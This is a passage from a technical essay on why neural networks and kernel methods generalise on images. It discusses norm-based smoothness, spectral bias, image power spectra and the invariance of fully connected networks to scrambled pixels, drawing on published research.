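where ‖f‖ is the kernel norm and d(x, x′)² = k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) is the squared distance between the two images as the kernel measures it. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), and d(x, x′) is never more than ‖x − x′‖/σ. Suppose σ = 5, the width that Belkin and colleagues used for MNIST, and ‖f‖ = 10. Turning one pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1, so it changes f by at most 2.

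This is function smoothness, and as with the linear inequality, scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not weaken it.

The inequality guarantees smoothness only on the scale set by the kernel. For a Gaussian kernel of width σ, the function f(x) = k(x₀, x) is a single bump around the image x₀, and its kernel norm is √k(x₀, x₀) = 1 for every σ. A narrow spike with σ = 0.01 therefore has the same norm as a broad bump with σ = 5, each measured under its own kernel. A function can also vary gently almost everywhere and still have an infinite norm, because every function with a finite norm under the Gaussian kernel has derivatives of all orders, which rules out even one slight kink.

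### What a penalty on network weights penalises

Training a network changes its features as well as the coefficients on them, so the weights are not coefficients in a fixed representation. Which functions, then, have small weights? Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, answered this exactly for two-layer networks with one input. Such a network computes

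f(x) = a₁[w₁x − b₁]₊ + a₂[w₂x − b₂]₊ + … + c,

where [z]₊ equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Engineers call this activation function ReLU. The penalty is half the sum of the squares of all the a's and w's, with the thresholds b left free.

Doubling a unit's w and b and halving its a leaves the function unchanged, so the penalty can always pick the cheapest way to split a unit's strength between its two weights. Since ½(a² + w²) ≥ |a||w|, with equality when the two are the same size, the cheapest split costs |a||w|. Each unit also puts one bend in the graph of f, where the slope changes by exactly |a||w|. Adding up the units, the penalty charges for the total change in slope, ∫|f″(x)|dx. The full answer is

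max( ∫|f″(x)|dx , |f′(−∞) + f′(+∞)| ),

where the second term covers functions such as a straight line, which never bend but still need units to produce them. A penalty on the squares of the weights has thus become a penalty on the absolute values of the bends, which is an ℓ1 norm.

A tent function rises from 0 to 1 over a distance ε and falls back to 0 over the same distance. Its slope changes by 1/ε, 2/ε and 1/ε in absolute value, and these add up to a norm of 4/ε. Narrow tents therefore have large norms, whereas a Gaussian bump of any width has norm 1 under a Gaussian kernel of matching width. No kernel norm could reproduce the tents' norms, because every kernel norm satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖f + g‖² + ‖f − g‖² = 2‖f‖² + 2‖g‖². Two tents with ε = 1, placed far apart, each have norm 4, and their sum and difference each have norm 8, so the left side is 128 and the right side is 64.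 Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion for networks with many inputs in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*.

A low cost does imply a smooth function. When each unit's weights are split between input and output to minimize the cost, the cost equals the sum of the |a|'s, where a is a unit's output weight after its input weights are rescaled to length 1. Moving the input a distance of 1 changes that unit's output by at most |a|, so it changes the whole network's output by at most the cost. This argument works for any number of inputs, so premise 3 holds for two-layer ReLU networks, with distance measured in the space of all images.

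But the norm alone does not determine what a network does between its training examples. Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the training points with straight lines achieves the minimum norm, and that other functions usually achieve it too, because bending gradually does not require a larger norm than bending abruptly. They fitted ten points with networks of 20 and 100 units. Both networks reached the minimum of 4.35 but computed visibly different functions.

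For functions of many inputs, Ongie and colleagues expressed the smallest norm a two-layer network needs to represent a function f in terms of the Radon transform, which gives the total of f over every flat slice through the input space. Roughly, this norm measures the size of the (d + 1)th derivative of those totals as the slice moves, where d is the number of inputs. They proved that the norm is finite if the derivatives of f up to order d + 1 are integrable, which for MNIST images means 785 derivatives. For a round bump of fixed height, the norm grows as 1/ε as the radius ε shrinks, as in one dimension. But almost any piecewise linear function that is zero outside a bounded region has infinite norm, even if its slopes are gentle. In two dimensions, they found a function that no two-layer network with bounded norm can represent but that a three-layer network can represent with a small norm,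 so which functions count as low-norm depends on the network's depth.

A cruder bound on smoothness applies to deeper networks. *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints* (Rosca, Weber and colleagues, 2020) defines a function's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in output and the change in input that caused it. The product of the layers' constants bounds the network's constant. The constant of a layer with weight matrix W is W's spectral norm, the most it can stretch any input, so small weights guarantee a smooth function. But the guarantee can be almost useless, because ten layers that each stretch by up to 2 give a bound of 1,024 even if no image ever undergoes the maximum stretch in all ten.

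Large weights therefore do not imply that a network's function is rough near real images. Rosca and colleagues compared two ways of making a small network smooth. Forcing every layer's spectral norm to be 1 badly reduced accuracy. Penalising steep changes only around the training data preserved accuracy and left the layers' norms fairly free. They point out that photographs fill a tiny part of the space of all images, so requiring smoothness everywhere wastes capacity on inputs that never occur.

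### More parameters, smaller norms

The best-known evidence that low norms help comes from double descent. As a model gets more parameters, its test error first falls and then rises, until the model has just enough parameters to fit the training data exactly. Beyond that point the error falls again. Belkin and colleagues showed this on 10,000 MNIST digits with a model that adds up random waves over the space of images and trains only their coefficients. With 10,000 waves, just enough to fit the data, the norm of the coefficients peaked and the model was useless as a classifier. With more waves, the norm and the test error both fell. The kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many waves was more accurate than any finite version.

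In that experiment, Belkin and colleagues solved directly for the least-norm fit, so the result supports the value of low norms but does not test whether training finds them. They also trained all the weights of two-layer networks on 4,000 digits, and the error fell for a second time once the networks had about 40,000 parameters. They said only that this was compatible with the "conjectured" small-norm bias of ordinary training.

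They also proved a guarantee for labels without noise. Let h* be the correct rule, h an exact fit, n the number of training examples and d the number of pixels. If the examples are spread evenly over a cube in the space of images, then with high probability the two functions differ at every point by less than

A × exp(−B(n/log n)^(1/d)) × (‖h*‖ + ‖h‖),

where A and B are constants and the norms are those of the Gaussian kernel. The least-norm fit gives the smallest bound, and its norm cannot exceed that of h*, which is itself an exact fit. For MNIST-sized images, however, the bound hardly shrinks with more data. With d = 784, going from 10 examples to 60,000 raises (n/log n)^(1/d) only from 1.002 to 1.011. Almost every point of that cube looks like static. A guarantee strong enough to account for real classifiers would have to use the fact that photographs occupy so little of it, which is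 Batterman and Woodward's general point about data.

### Random labels cost more

The smoothness inequality also shows why fitting arbitrary labels requires a function with a large norm. If two training images have targets +1 and −1 and lie a distance d(x, x′) apart, any function that fits both has a norm of at least 2/d(x, x′). Random labels in ten classes differ for about 90 per cent of pairs, however close the images are. With the true labels, very similar digits usually belong to the same class, so fewer close pairs force the norm to be large. The smallest possible squared norm of a function that fits all the labels is yᵀK⁻¹y, which is larger when more of y lies along eigenvectors of K with small eigenvalues.

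Zhang and colleagues report that forcing a kernel method to fit random labels on extra images gives a much larger norm than the least-norm solution. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017), Neyshabur and colleagues found the same pattern in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, several norm-based measures were higher for networks that had fitted random labels than for networks that had fitted the true ones. So Batterman and Woodward's supposition about random labels is right. These results also mean that a network's norm partly reflects how hard the labels were to fit, and that training can increase the norm whenever the labels require it.

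### Where the norm account fails

Fits with lower norms do not always generalise better. In kernel experiments on MNIST, Zhang and colleagues passed the images through a set of wavelet filters before solving for the least-norm fit. This halved the test error, from 1.2 to 0.6 per cent, but raised the norm from about 220 to 390. The two norms belong to different kernels, so they are not directly comparable, and the least-norm fit may still be the best within either kernel. But in that case the choice of kernel matters at least as much as the preference for low norm.

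Comparisons between trained networks have the same difficulty. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 greatly changes the weight norm but leaves the function unchanged. In a network without thresholds, doubling every weight makes the outputs larger but leaves every image's label the same. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 candidate predictors of the gap between training and test performance, using over 10,000 trained convolutional networks. Many of the norm-based predictors did badly, and for some, larger norms went with better generalisation rather than worse.

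Explicit penalties on the weights also had little effect in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. Removing the penalty, known as weight decay, lowered their main network's test accuracy from 86.0 to 85.8 per cent and that of a three-layer fully connected network from 53.4 to 52.4 per cent. With the penalty, these networks could still fit random labels. These results show that the networks' good performance does not depend on the penalty, but they do not refute premise 2, because an implicit preference for low norms might make the explicit penalty redundant.

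The clearest counterexample comes from matrix factorisation, in Razin and Cohen's 2020 paper *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*. A learner has to complete a two-by-two table in which the top right and bottom left entries are 1, the bottom right entry is 0, and the top left entry is missing. If the learner minimised a norm such as the square root of the sum of the squared entries, it would fill in 0.

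The learner can also build the table as a product of two or more matrices and train them all by gradient descent with very small steps. This is a deep network without activation functions. The determinant of the table is the top left entry times the bottom right, minus the product of the other two. Under suitable starting conditions, it never changes sign during training. If it starts out positive, the top left entry times the bottom right must always exceed the product of the other two, which is approaching 1. When the bottom right entry has shrunk to 0.01, the top left must be about 100 or more. As the error goes to zero, the top left entry goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the table. Training here is clearly biased towards simple tables, but it reduces their effective rank, not their norm. Relative to its size, the table gets closer and closer to one in which the two rows are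 multiples of each other.

### Heavy-tailed weights

For premise 2, Batterman and Woodward rely on Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, who studied pre-trained networks, including well-known image classifiers. Starting in 2018, they multiplied each weight matrix by its transpose and examined the eigenvalues of the result, which are the squares of the matrix's stretching factors. For a large matrix of independent random numbers, these eigenvalues fall in a band with sharp edges. Martin and Mahoney found such a band, with a few outliers, in small, old networks. In most large modern networks, the sharp edge was gone and the number of eigenvalues fell off slowly as a power law, forming a heavy tail. They read this as a sign that training regularises the weights without any explicit penalty.

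A heavy-tailed spectrum does not imply a low norm. Multiplying all the weights in a layer by ten makes every eigenvalue a hundred times larger and the norm ten times larger, but leaves the power-law exponent unchanged. The exponent describes how a matrix's strength is spread over its directions, not how much there is in total. If anything, a heavy tail suggests less smoothness for a given overall norm, because more of the strength is in the few largest stretching factors, and the largest one sets the layer's Lipschitz constant. Martin and Mahoney later compared hundreds of published models and found that norm-based measures tracked test accuracy among well-trained networks but often failed to distinguish these from badly trained ones. Measures based on the power law did better.

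### Slow functions first

Many researchers now describe the bias of training by frequency instead of norm, meaning response frequency, not image frequency. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a function of one variable, the sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, so the fast waves accounted for most of the error.

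Their explanation is based on the weights. They proved an upper limit on how strongly a ReLU network can express a given frequency. The limit falls as the frequency rises and grows with the size of the weights. Gradient descent enlarges the weights only gradually, so the network learns the fast waves later. In the experiment, the spectral norms of the layers did rise as the network learned the faster waves. This link between low norm and low frequency is consistent with premises 2 and 3, but the finding is about the order of learning. A network that trains until it fits everything will fit the fast waves too.

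The bias also depends on how the data lie in the input space. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane and trained a network to learn waves along it. The more petals the flower had, the more easily the network learned fast waves. A function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along a curve that winds back and forth. If photographs also lie on a complicated surface within the space of all images, a classifier can be a smooth function of the whole input and still change its output often from photograph to photograph.

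A small experiment in Lu's *Frequency Regularization* (2025) gives direct evidence that weight penalties suppress fast variation. Lu trained a three-layer ReLU network on the sum of three sine waves. With moderate weight decay, the share of each wave that the network captured fell by 3 per cent for the slow wave, 43 per cent for the middle wave and 34 per cent for the fast wave. Even without the penalty, the network captured only 7 per cent of the fast wave. Ten times as much weight decay also reduced the captured share of the slow wave by 30 per cent.

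Lu also trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, and reported that weight decay suppressed the high frequencies of its filters and raised accuracy from 92.0 to 94.5 per cent. But these are spatial frequencies across the picture, not response frequencies. Lu's measure compares the high-frequency energy of the weights at the end of training with that at the start, so it would also show suppression if weight decay simply shrank all the weights.

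### The bias depends on the activation function

Teney and colleagues asked how much of this preference exists before any training. They gave networks random weights and measured the frequencies present in the resulting functions, mostly using two inputs so that they could plot each function as an image. With ReLU, nearly all the random networks computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth and however large their weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, larger weights or more layers made the functions vary much faster. Residual connections, which let a layer's input skip past it, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values, both made the functions vary more slowly. Width made no difference.

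These results weaken the link between small weights and slowly varying functions. In a ReLU network, larger weights mostly scale up the outputs without changing the function's shape, so the network prefers slowly varying functions whatever the size of its weights. In a tanh network, this preference does depend on the weights being small. In both cases the bias comes from the architecture, which engineers chose. Teney and colleagues suggest that ReLU became popular partly because its preference suits common data.

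They also tested whether the slowest-varying functions are the best. They trained networks on images of handwritten digits, each with a band of colour attached. The target rose with both the digit and the strength of the colour, so a network could fit the training set using either. Networks tuned to favour very slowly varying functions relied on the colour. Accuracy at recognising the digit peaked at an intermediate setting and fell when the preferred functions varied too fast.

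### Measuring frequency in image classifiers

A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs, too many to compute its full frequency spectrum. In *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2022), Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs instead blended one test image gradually into another in 50 to 100 steps and calculated how much of the variation in the network's output along the way was at high frequencies. For CIFAR-10 they used 200 pairs of images from each class and 200 pairs from each of the 45 combinations of two classes.

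As training went on, the networks' outputs varied more slowly between images of the same class and faster between images of different classes. Better architectures, more training data, better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and training a second network to imitate the first all widened this gap and raised accuracy. The more accurate networks had higher-frequency functions overall, but lower frequencies near the examples of each class. On ImageNet the gap also widened with training, but within classes the outputs came to vary more slowly in some types of network and faster in others. One ImageNet network's outputs varied more within classes whose images looked less alike.

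The better classifiers were flat where the label stays the same and steep where it has to change, so they were not the smoothest ones. A single norm cannot express this pattern, because it limits the slope everywhere at once, and steeper transitions between classes need a larger norm. However, the between-class measurements use blended images, such as half dog and half truck, so they mostly describe the network on inputs that would never occur in use. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the pattern reflects how well the network has clustered the classes.

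Fridovich-Keil and colleagues also examined how response frequency and image frequency interact. They added a wave to the training labels that varied along a chosen direction in the space of images. Each direction was itself a striped image with a particular spatial frequency. The networks learned the wave more readily when the stripes were broad than when they were fine or the image was uniform. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues offered three possible reasons, which their experiment could not separate: training images cover these directions more densely, fine stripes are faint in photographs, or convolutional networks learn broad patterns more easily regardless of the data.

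### Different tasks suit different strengths of bias

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested whether strengthening a network's preference for slow functions would have the same effect, good or bad, on every image task, as it should if slow functions suited all photographs. They used CLIP, a large OpenAI model that learned to match images with captions. They adjusted the strength of the preference by smoothing the activation function in one type of network and rescaling layer normalisation in another, then trained the models further on particular tasks.

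For CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets made to resemble it, the best setting gave a distinctly stronger bias than the original model had. In a ResNet-50 version, average accuracy rose from 90.7 to 92.1 per cent. For iWildCam, a set of pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, the best setting was milder, and the average score rose from 34.9 to 36.6. A transformer version, which started with a stronger bias, did best on iWildCam when Chang and colleagues weakened that bias. A weaker bias also improved resistance to deliberate attacks. Against one standard attack, ResNet-50's accuracy dropped from 41 to 27 per cent at the setting that was best for CIFAR-10.

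The gains on the two image collections are all below four points and mostly below two, and only a handful of settings were tried. But the best setting for each collection was the same in both ResNets, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Chang and colleagues also cite follow-up work by Teney's group, which trained the activation functions and likewise found that the best strength of bias varies by task.

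Their measure of simplicity needs care for the same reason as Lu's. It divides the network's sensitivity to coarse structure by its sensitivity to fine detail. The older measure, which tracked how much the output varied along a blend of two images, showed no consistent trend when they adjusted the models. Their evidence therefore mostly concerns how far a classifier should ignore fine detail. They guess that the difference between the collections arises because CIFAR-10 pictures are so small that most of what identifies the object is coarse, while telling animals apart in larger, more cluttered pictures takes finer detail.

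## How does the smoothness of images affect the norm of a classifier?

The norm of a linear classifier depends only on its coefficients, but the smoothness of images affects how large those coefficients must be for the output to differ noticeably from one image to the next. Smooth photographs contain strong broad patterns and faint fine ones, so a classifier can respond to a broad pattern with small coefficients but needs large ones to respond to fine detail.

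### What a faint pattern costs

Break each image into waves, as the power spectrum does, and let s be the strength of a wave with spatial frequency k. Across a collection of photographs, s has variance γ_k. A classifier that responds only to this wave computes w × s for some coefficient w, so its output has variance w²γ_k. For the output to have a variance of 1, the squared weight must be

w² = 1/γ_k.

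Suppose the power spectrum is exactly 1/k², so that γ_k = 1/k². A classifier then needs a squared weight of 1 to use a wave of frequency 1, and 64 to use a wave of frequency 8. On whitened images every wave has the same variance, say 1, so both waves need a squared weight of 1.

Most classifiers use many waves. In CIFAR-10 the strengths of different waves are nearly uncorrelated, so the variances of their contributions add up. If a share v_k² of the output's variance comes from wave k, the squared ℓ2 norm of the coefficients is

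‖w‖² = v₁²/γ₁ + v₂²/γ₂ + v₃²/γ₃ + …

A classifier that takes half of its variance from frequency 1 and half from frequency 8 has a squared norm of 32.5. If it instead takes 99 per cent from frequency 1 and 1 per cent from frequency 8, its squared norm is 1.63, and frequency 8 accounts for 39 per cent of that.

A function with a limited norm has a limited slope, so it can separate two groups of images only if they lie far enough apart. For example, a linear function with coefficients of norm 1 can change its output by at most 1 when the image moves a distance of 1 in the space of all images. Smooth photographs lie far apart mainly in their broad patterns. They have a standard deviation of 1 along the direction of the frequency-1 wave but only 1/8 along that of the frequency-8 wave, so the same slope produces an eight times larger spread of outputs along the frequency-1 direction.

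The extra norm needed to use a faint wave makes no difference if the examples determine the function completely. A linear model with more examples than pixels has a single best fit, and whitening the images does not change its predictions. The preference for low norm matters when there are fewer examples than pixels, or when training stops early. *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable* (Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) analyzes early stopping. If the coefficients start at zero and training proceeds in very small steps, the coefficient along a direction of variance γ reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−γt) of its final value by time t. When the frequency-1 coefficient has reached 95 per cent of its final value, the frequency-8 coefficient has reached less than 5 per cent of its own. On whitened images, both coefficients approach their final values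 at the same rate.

### Functions that are not linear

The same calculation works for kernel methods once the waves are replaced by suitable functions of the whole image. The features that a kernel method uses have principal directions across the dataset, just as pixels do. The position of an image along one of these directions, rescaled to have a mean square of 1, is a function of the image called an eigenfunction, and the mean square before rescaling is its eigenvalue λ. If f is a sum of eigenfunctions with coefficients v₁, v₂ and so on, its squared kernel norm is

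‖f‖² = v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + v₃²/λ₃ + …

So an eigenfunction with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm, for the same reason that a faint wave does. But it is hard to find the eigenvalues, which depend on the images as well as on the kernel. Rizzi, Wortsman Zurich and Loureiro (2026) explain in *Learning between the peaks* that, until recently, researchers could mostly find them only for data that vary equally in every direction.

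Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*, propose a simple approximation for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two images and the inner product between them. (The inner product multiplies matching pixels and adds up the results.) Gaussian kernels qualify, and so do the kernels that describe very wide fully connected networks. Let γ₁, γ₂ and so on be the ranked variances of the dataset. The eigenfunctions are approximately polynomials in the principal components, with eigenvalues

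λ_α = c_|α| × γ₁^α₁ × γ₂^α₂ × γ₃^α₃ × …

Here α₁ is the number of times the first component appears in the polynomial, α₂ is the number for the second, and |α| is the total, which is the polynomial's degree. c_|α| depends on the degree and the kernel, but not on which components the polynomial uses.

The one-dimensional case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose each "image" is a single number x with variance γ, and the kernel is Gaussian with a width σ much larger than the spread of x. The features are then close to 1, x/σ, x²/(√2 σ²) and so on, each much smaller than the last. The largest principal direction is nearly the constant function. The next is x/√γ, with eigenvalue γ/σ². The third comes from removing the part of x² that overlaps with the constant, which leaves (x²/γ − 1)/√2, with eigenvalue γ²/σ⁴. Continuing in this way produces the Hermite polynomials, and each further power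 of x multiplies the eigenvalue by γ/σ². When images have many components, the principal directions are products of these polynomials, and their eigenvalues are the products of the corresponding eigenvalues.

For Gaussian data, Karkada and colleagues proved that the approximation becomes exact as the kernel gets wider. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, independently proved that the true eigenvalues stay within constant factors of such products when the kernel depends only on the inner product. Rizzi and colleagues then proved that for polynomial kernels the product formula becomes exact as the number of pixels grows, if the i-th largest variance falls no faster than 1/i. The New Jersey woodland images meet this condition with an exponent of 0.91, but ImageNet doesn't, because its exponent is 1.23.

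The next table continues the example with a Gaussian kernel of width σ = √10 and the same variances as before. Each entry is the squared kernel norm of a function whose output has variance 1. The entries omit a factor that depends on the total variance of the images. This factor is the same for every function in a column but differs between the two columns, so only entries in the same column are comparable.

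| Function of the image | Cost on photographs | Cost on whitened images |
|---|---|---|
| One wave of frequency 1 | 10 | 10 |
| One wave of frequency 8 | 640 | 10 |
| Product of two different waves of frequency 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Product of a frequency-1 and a frequency-8 wave | 6,400 | 100 |
| Product of two different waves of frequency 8 | 409,600 | 100 |

On whitened images, a function's norm depends only on its degree. On photographs, the product of two low-frequency components of the image has a smaller norm than a single high-frequency component. A kernel method trained on photographs will therefore learn some nonlinear functions of the broad layout before it learns even a linear function of fine detail.

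Correlations among many pixels can have a modest norm if they are correlations between broad patterns. This eases the tension in Batterman and Woodward's account between a preference for low norms and classifiers that compute complicated correlations among three or more pixels. Such classifiers need polynomials of degree three or higher. In the example, the norm penalty is 1,000 for a product of three different broad waves and about 262 million for a product of three frequency-8 waves.

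### Tests on real images

Karkada and colleagues tested the formula by predicting learning curves, which show how test error falls as the number of training examples grows. They used ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, photographs of house numbers from SVHN, and CIFAR-5m, a set of more than five million artificial images made to resemble CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they computed the covariance of the pixels and used 80,000 labelled images to estimate how much of the labels each polynomial accounts for. They put both into existing equations for the test error of a kernel method, without having to compute the kernel's table of similarities between images.

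The theory's predictions closely matched the measured errors, both for artificial targets and for real tasks such as telling vehicles from animals. For individual polynomials on ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many examples the kernel method would need to bring the error below one half. Assuming instead that the images vary equally in every direction greatly changed the predicted curves, so the steepness of the covariance spectrum has a large effect on how kernel methods learn from photographs.

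The participation ratio is one measure of how steep the spectrum is. It is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances, and it equals the number of dimensions when all the variances are equal. For CIFAR-5m, whose images have 3,072 numbers each, the ratio is only about 9. A 32 by 32 greyscale picture with ImageNet's exponent would have a ratio of about 12.

The formula fails when the kernel is too narrow. On artificial data whose largest variance was 0.83, the predictions failed once the width fell to about 1. It also fails for kernels with a sharp point where two images coincide, including those of ReLU networks, if the participation ratio is too low. A ratio of about 20 was usually enough, so Karkada and colleagues partly whitened the images in some of these experiments and rescaled each image to the same length. Their test of ReLU network kernels on photographs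 therefore used images with a flatter spectrum than the originals.

The remaining cause of failure is data that are too far from Gaussian. The match was best for CIFAR-10, worse for SVHN, worse still for MNIST, and poor for a table of facts about mushrooms, although the rough trend held even there. The good match for photographs may seem odd, since their contrasts have heavy tails. Karkada and colleagues have no precise definition of "Gaussian enough", and they based their comparison on histograms of the first four principal components, which looked close to bell curves in CIFAR-10. Their results suggest that non-Gaussian structure, such as the borders of objects, has little effect on a function's norm, though it can still strongly affect which functions give the right labels.

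The results above concern kernel methods, whose features stay fixed. Karkada and colleagues also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 8,192 units, whose features changed during training. Each network had to learn a single polynomial of either Gaussian data or CIFAR-5m images. Polynomials with larger eigenvalues λ took less time to learn to a given error, in the order the formula predicted. The time grew as 1/√λ, compared with 1/λ when the networks were set up to behave like kernel methods. A frequency-8 wave would thus take about 64 times as long as a frequency-1 wave under the kernel rule, but about 8 times as long in a network that learns features. These experiments used artificial targets and measured training time instead of norm, but they suggest that ordinary networks have a weaker form of the same preference.

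### Labels have to depend on the strong patterns

We have seen which functions have a low norm on photographs, but not whether those functions classify photographs correctly. If cats and dogs differed only in their finest texture, the smoothness of images would mean that the right classifier needed a high norm, and a preference for low norms would make learning harder.

Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived a formula that makes this exact. On average, a kernel method trained on n examples recovers a fraction

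L = λ/(λ + κ)

of the target's coefficient on an eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ, where κ is the same for every eigenfunction. If the method fits the training data exactly, κ takes the value that makes all the fractions add up to n. So n examples provide n units of learning, which the method divides among the eigenfunctions according to their eigenvalues. With labels free of noise, the expected test error is the sum of (1 − L)²v² over all the eigenfunctions, multiplied by n/(n − ΣL²).

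Greyscale pictures of 32 by 32 pixels have 1,024 components. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to 1/i and a linear model is trained on 100 pictures, κ is about 0.036. The table gives the model's test error for targets that depend on only one component. Always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

| Component that determines the target | Fraction recovered | Test error | Test error on whitened images |
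|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 97% | 0.002 | 0.90 |
| 10th | 73% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 100th | 22% | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1,000th | 3% | 1.29 | 0.90 |

Whitening spreads the 100 units evenly, so the model recovers about 10 per cent of every component. Compared with whitened data, the steep spectrum gives far better results if the target depends on the strongest components, but worse results if it depends on the weakest. In the last row, the model does worse than it would by always predicting the average, because it fits the training targets with strong components that are unrelated to them. Canatar and colleagues describe the same effect for data spread evenly over a sphere, where the parts of a target that the method cannot yet learn act as noise.

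Cumulative power measures how well the labels match the kernel. It is the share of the target's variance in the first k eigenfunctions. With the same kernel and images, a target with higher cumulative power at every k has lower relative error, however many examples there are.

Two experiments by Canatar and colleagues show how much the labels matter. In the first, they used the kernel of a very wide two-layer network to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, and then eights from nines. The eigenvalues were nearly the same for both pairs of digits, but the error fell faster for zeros and ones, whose labels had more of their power in the leading eigenfunctions. In the second, they compared MNIST with CIFAR-10 using a Gaussian kernel. The eigenvalues were again similar, but the labels' cumulative powers were very different. Since the images differed within each comparison, the guarantee does not strictly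 apply, and Canatar and colleagues call the explanation heuristic. But if the eigenvalues are similar, the spectrum of the images cannot explain why one task is easier than another.

### How many examples a steep spectrum saves

When the labels do depend on the strong components, the saving can be enormous. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, studied a simplified world in which images have d dimensions and the label depends on only d₀ of them. The images have variance r² along each of these d₀ directions and variance 1 along each of the others. For kernels of the same general type as before, they proved that the number of examples needed depends on an effective dimension,

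d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²).

When the number of examples is somewhat above d_eff^ℓ but well below d_eff^(ℓ+1), the kernel method learns the target's polynomial components up to degree ℓ and almost nothing of higher degree.

The table applies this to the sizes used in the simulations, d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. The theorem holds in the limit of many dimensions, so the counts are rough and ignore constants and logarithms.

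| Variance r² of the relevant directions | Effective dimension | Examples for degree 2 | Examples for degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | about 1 million | about 1 billion |
| 8 | 128 | about 16,000 | about 2 million |
| 64 | 16 | about 256 | about 4,000 |

At r² = 64, the kernel method needs about as many examples as it would if the 16 relevant directions were known in advance. Making those directions even stronger does not reduce the number of examples further.

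In real photographs, variance declines gradually from strong to weak directions instead of dropping sharply, but the effect is similar. Rizzi and colleagues studied Gaussian data whose i-th largest variance falls as i^(−a), with a between 0 and 1. If the target depends closely enough on the leading components, its degree-m part becomes learnable with about d^(m(1−a)) examples, instead of the d^m needed when all the variances are equal. For d = 1,024, a = 0.5 and m = 2, that is about a thousand examples instead of a million.

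When a is greater than 1, the total variance divided by the largest variance stops growing with the number of pixels. With ImageNet's exponent it would never exceed about 5. Under these assumptions, raising the resolution of images adds many dimensions without making the images much harder to learn from. Rizzi and colleagues also found that, in this case, the error no longer declines gradually with more data if the target's dependence on weaker components falls off too slowly.

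Ghorbani and colleagues stated explicitly that their explanation works only if low spatial frequencies contain most of the variance in photographs and most of the information that determines the label. They treated the claim about labels as a hypothesis. The mathematics cannot show whether it holds for real classes, because that depends on what the pictures contain.

Ghorbani and colleagues also found that a steep spectrum matters less for networks that learn their features. The smallest error a two-layer network of a given width can achieve has an upper limit that does not depend on r, because the network can align its first-layer weights with the 16 relevant directions. In simulations, the error of trained networks still rose as r fell, though much more slowly than that of the kernel method. They did not explain why it still rose.

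### Scrambling the pixels

The norms in these examples depend on the variances of the components, and the formulas don't depend on which pixels are neighbours. Wadia and colleagues proved that image smoothness can't help a network whose first layer connects every unit to every pixel, except through these variances.

The first layer of a network computes Z = WX, where the columns of X are the training images and W is the layer's weight matrix. The later layers receive only Z. Each step of gradient descent changes W by GXᵀ, where the matrix G depends only on Z, the later weights and the labels. So Z changes by GXᵀX, where the entries of XᵀX are the inner products between pairs of training images. Similarly, the change in the first layer's output on a test image depends on that image only through its inner products with the training images.

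If the distribution of the starting weights is isotropic, meaning that rotating the space of images does not change it, then the distribution of the starting values of Z also depends on the images only through their inner products. Otherwise, the starting weights could carry other information about the pixels. Independent Gaussian weights, the usual choice, are isotropic. With isotropic starting weights, the distribution of the trained network's predictions depends only on the training labels and the inner products of the images. The proof works for any loss function and any arrangement of later layers.

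Applying the same random permutation of pixel positions to every training and test image leaves the inner product of any two images unchanged, because it only changes the order in which the products are added. For example, the inner product of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6) is 4 + 10 + 18 = 32. Moving the last pixel to the front of both images gives (3, 1, 2) and (6, 4, 5), whose inner product is 18 + 4 + 10 = 32. The theorem therefore implies that a fully connected network learns the scrambled photographs exactly as well as the originals, on average over its random starting weights.

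We can also see this directly. Every set of starting weights for the original images has a matching set for the scrambled ones, with the first layer's weights permuted in the same way as the pixels. The two sets are equally likely and give the same outputs. Each training step preserves the match, so every training run on the originals has an equally likely counterpart on the scrambled images that makes the same predictions. This argument doesn't require Gaussian starting weights, only that the weights attached to different pixels are drawn independently from the same distribution.

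The theorem covers more than permutations, because any rotation or reflection of the space of images preserves inner products. For example, reversing the sign of every second pixel turns the smooth row (0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53) into (0.50, −0.51, 0.52, −0.53), which is no longer smooth. Inner products stay the same because the sign changes in the two images cancel when their pixels are multiplied. Replacing the pixels with the strengths of the waves also preserves inner products, even though the inputs no longer correspond to positions in a picture. A fully connected network would learn equally well in each case.

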